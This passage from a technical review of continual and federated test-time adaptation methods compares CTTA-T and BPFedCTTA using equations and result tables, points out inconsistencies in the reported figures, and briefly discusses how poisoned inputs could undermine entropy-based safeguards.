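| CoTTA | 47.7% | 23.8% | 16.0% |
| SAR | 53.1% | 52.8% | 50.4% |
| CTTA-T | 57.7% | 57.6% | 57.7% |

All six rival methods did worse than the unadapted model in all three task orders, even with a second, more robust starting model. The text comes from existing question-answering datasets, but the researchers arranged the tasks, so the streams do not show how often a deployed model would encounter such changes.

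CTTA-T is a student-teacher method that runs the teacher several times with dropout. It estimates uncertainty from the agreement between these runs, and uses the estimate to correct uncertain predictions and discard unreliable ones. It also adjusts how fast the teacher updates to the size of the shift, and applies CoTTA's random restoration to the teacher instead of the student. Averaged over all six streams, the full method scored 55.9%, compared with 54.2% for the unadapted model. It scored 47.6% without restoration, and 45.3% without either restoration or the uncertainty estimate. Adding restoration therefore raised the score more than adding the uncertainty estimate did.

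Liu and colleagues also tried an ordinary confidence filter, which did worse than no filter. They attribute this to shifts that make the model overconfident in wrong answers, so the filter can discard useful examples and keep harmful ones.

### Many users and one shared model

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train copies of a shared model and send back weight changes instead of their data. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes a version with TTA, in which each client adapts the shared model to its own unlabelled stream. A server then adds a weighted average of the clients' changes to the shared model, so one client's mistakes can affect the other clients.

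*Towards Stable Federated Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Wild World* (CVPR 2026) introduces BPFedCTTA, a method for clients that arrive one after another. It restrains each client's adaptation with a Bayesian prior and uses an uncertainty gate to control how much of the result reaches the shared model. A summary of the paper on the Paper Notes website gives the equations and results, with some inconsistencies.

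According to that summary, client $k$ starts from the shared weights $\theta_G$ and looks for

$$\theta'_k=\arg\min_\theta\Big(\mathcal L_{\mathrm{EM}}(\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_G)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\theta_G)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{EM}}$ is the entropy loss and $\Sigma_0$ is the prior covariance. The server then applies

$$\theta_G\leftarrow\theta_G+\gamma\,w_k(\theta'_k-\theta_G),\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{-\beta\sigma_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta\sigma_j}} .$$

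Here $\sigma_k$ is the average entropy of the client's predictions after adaptation, $\gamma$ is the server's learning rate, and $\beta$ sets how much more weight the server gives to clients with confident predictions. The sum has to include other clients, because with only one client the weight would always be 1.

The next client's prior is centred on the updated shared model. If the server accepts a bad update, that centre moves, so prior drift can pass from one user to the next.

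The strongest evidence comes from a test in which models trained on street scenes in clear weather adapted to four kinds of bad weather. The scores measure how much the predicted image regions overlap with the true ones, so higher is better.

| Version | First sequence | Fourth sequence |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| TENT | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| Prior only | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| TENT with gate | 58.5 | 58.1 |
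| Prior and gate | 62.9 | 65.2 |

Each safeguard alone slowed the decline, but only the combination improved over time. The closest competitor, a method from *FedCTTA* (Rajib, Iftee and colleagues, 2025), rose from 61.7 to 63.3. These results suggest that controlling what enters the shared model can help when clients have different data.

The classification results are less convincing. In the main comparison, BPFedCTTA reaches 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR100-C and its best rival reaches 65.6%, but in the ablation the full method reaches only 64.6%. On CIFAR10-C, BPFedCTTA leads by 68.4% to 68.1% in the main comparison but reaches 67.7% in the ablation. If the ablation figures are right, BPFedCTTA is less accurate than its best rival on both datasets.

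The gate is also weak. With the best value of $\beta$, 0.2, and the 19 classes that street scenes of this kind usually have, the most confident client can count at most $19^{0.2}\approx1.8$ times as much as the least confident. Replacing entropy with the average of ten random dropout runs reduced forgetting on CIFAR10-C from 4.2% to 3.5%, but took 14 times as long per client.

### Inputs chosen to cause harm

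An adapting classifier trains on the images it classifies, so anyone who supplies inputs has some influence over its later predictions. When a frozen classifier misreads a strange image, only that prediction is affected. Researchers reported at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop that deliberately chosen inputs can degrade an adapting model. *FedPoisonTTP* covers poisoning attacks on federated adaptation, where a malicious client could also affect other users.

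An entropy-based gate measures only confidence, so it would not reliably detect an input on which the model is confidently wrong. The toy classifier's mean entropy fell from 0.55 to 0.40 as it collapsed. BPFedCTTA's gate would give the collapsed model about 3% more weight than the original with $\beta=0.2$ and about twice the weight with $\beta=5$, so making the gate stricter would make this failure worse.

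Weighting individual images by their entropy, as Corrales and Ríos Insua suggest, has the same flaw. An image that a two-class model misclassifies with 99% confidence would keep 92% of its weight. However, each such image has a small entropy gradient, which limits its individual effect.

The local prior in BPFedCTTA may or may not help, because the summary describes it in two incompatible ways. In the text, a confident model gets a tighter prior, which would restrain a confidently wrong client. In the formula,

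$$\Sigma_0^{-1}=\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{\bar H}{\sigma_0^2}\Big),$$

the prior gets tighter as the average entropy $\bar H$ rises, so a confidently wrong client would have more freedom to move. The mistake could be in the paper or in the summary, and anyone implementing the method would need to check.

A distribution over the weights would not reliably reveal wrong pseudo-labels, because they can narrow it just as correct ones do. The mixed prior that Lyu and colleagues use in VCoTTA also cannot correct a mistake that the source model and the teacher share.

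Source-weighted priors and resets are more promising here because they don't have to detect bad inputs to limit how far the model can move. Neither prevents harm before the model reaches that limit.

A server could also test each client's update on a few labelled images before accepting it. Like DIPTTA's labelled synthetic images, these would reveal a complete collapse but might not reveal errors that occur only in fog.

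The main experiments with STAD and BayesTTA, and the BPFedCTTA results in the summary, test the methods on natural or simulated variation. They include no malicious inputs, which would be a harder test. *Latte* (Bao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a theoretical guarantee of robustness to clients with out-of-distribution data, but such clients differ from those that choose inputs to cause errors.

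### Evidence from real operation

All the experimental results in this section come from running models on recorded data. This data can include real changes over many years, but the model's decisions don't affect which data it receives next. In a moving vehicle, they can. If the vehicle slows down because its classifier labels an object as a truck, its next images will differ from those it would have received at full speed.

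An operator could measure the effect of adaptation in real use by running a frozen copy of the model on the same inputs. Only the images on which the two models disagree need labels, since on the rest both are right or both are wrong. Suppose they disagree on 10% of images, and people label a random sample of 200 of these. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimated accuracy gain from adaptation over all images is more than 1.7 percentage points too high.
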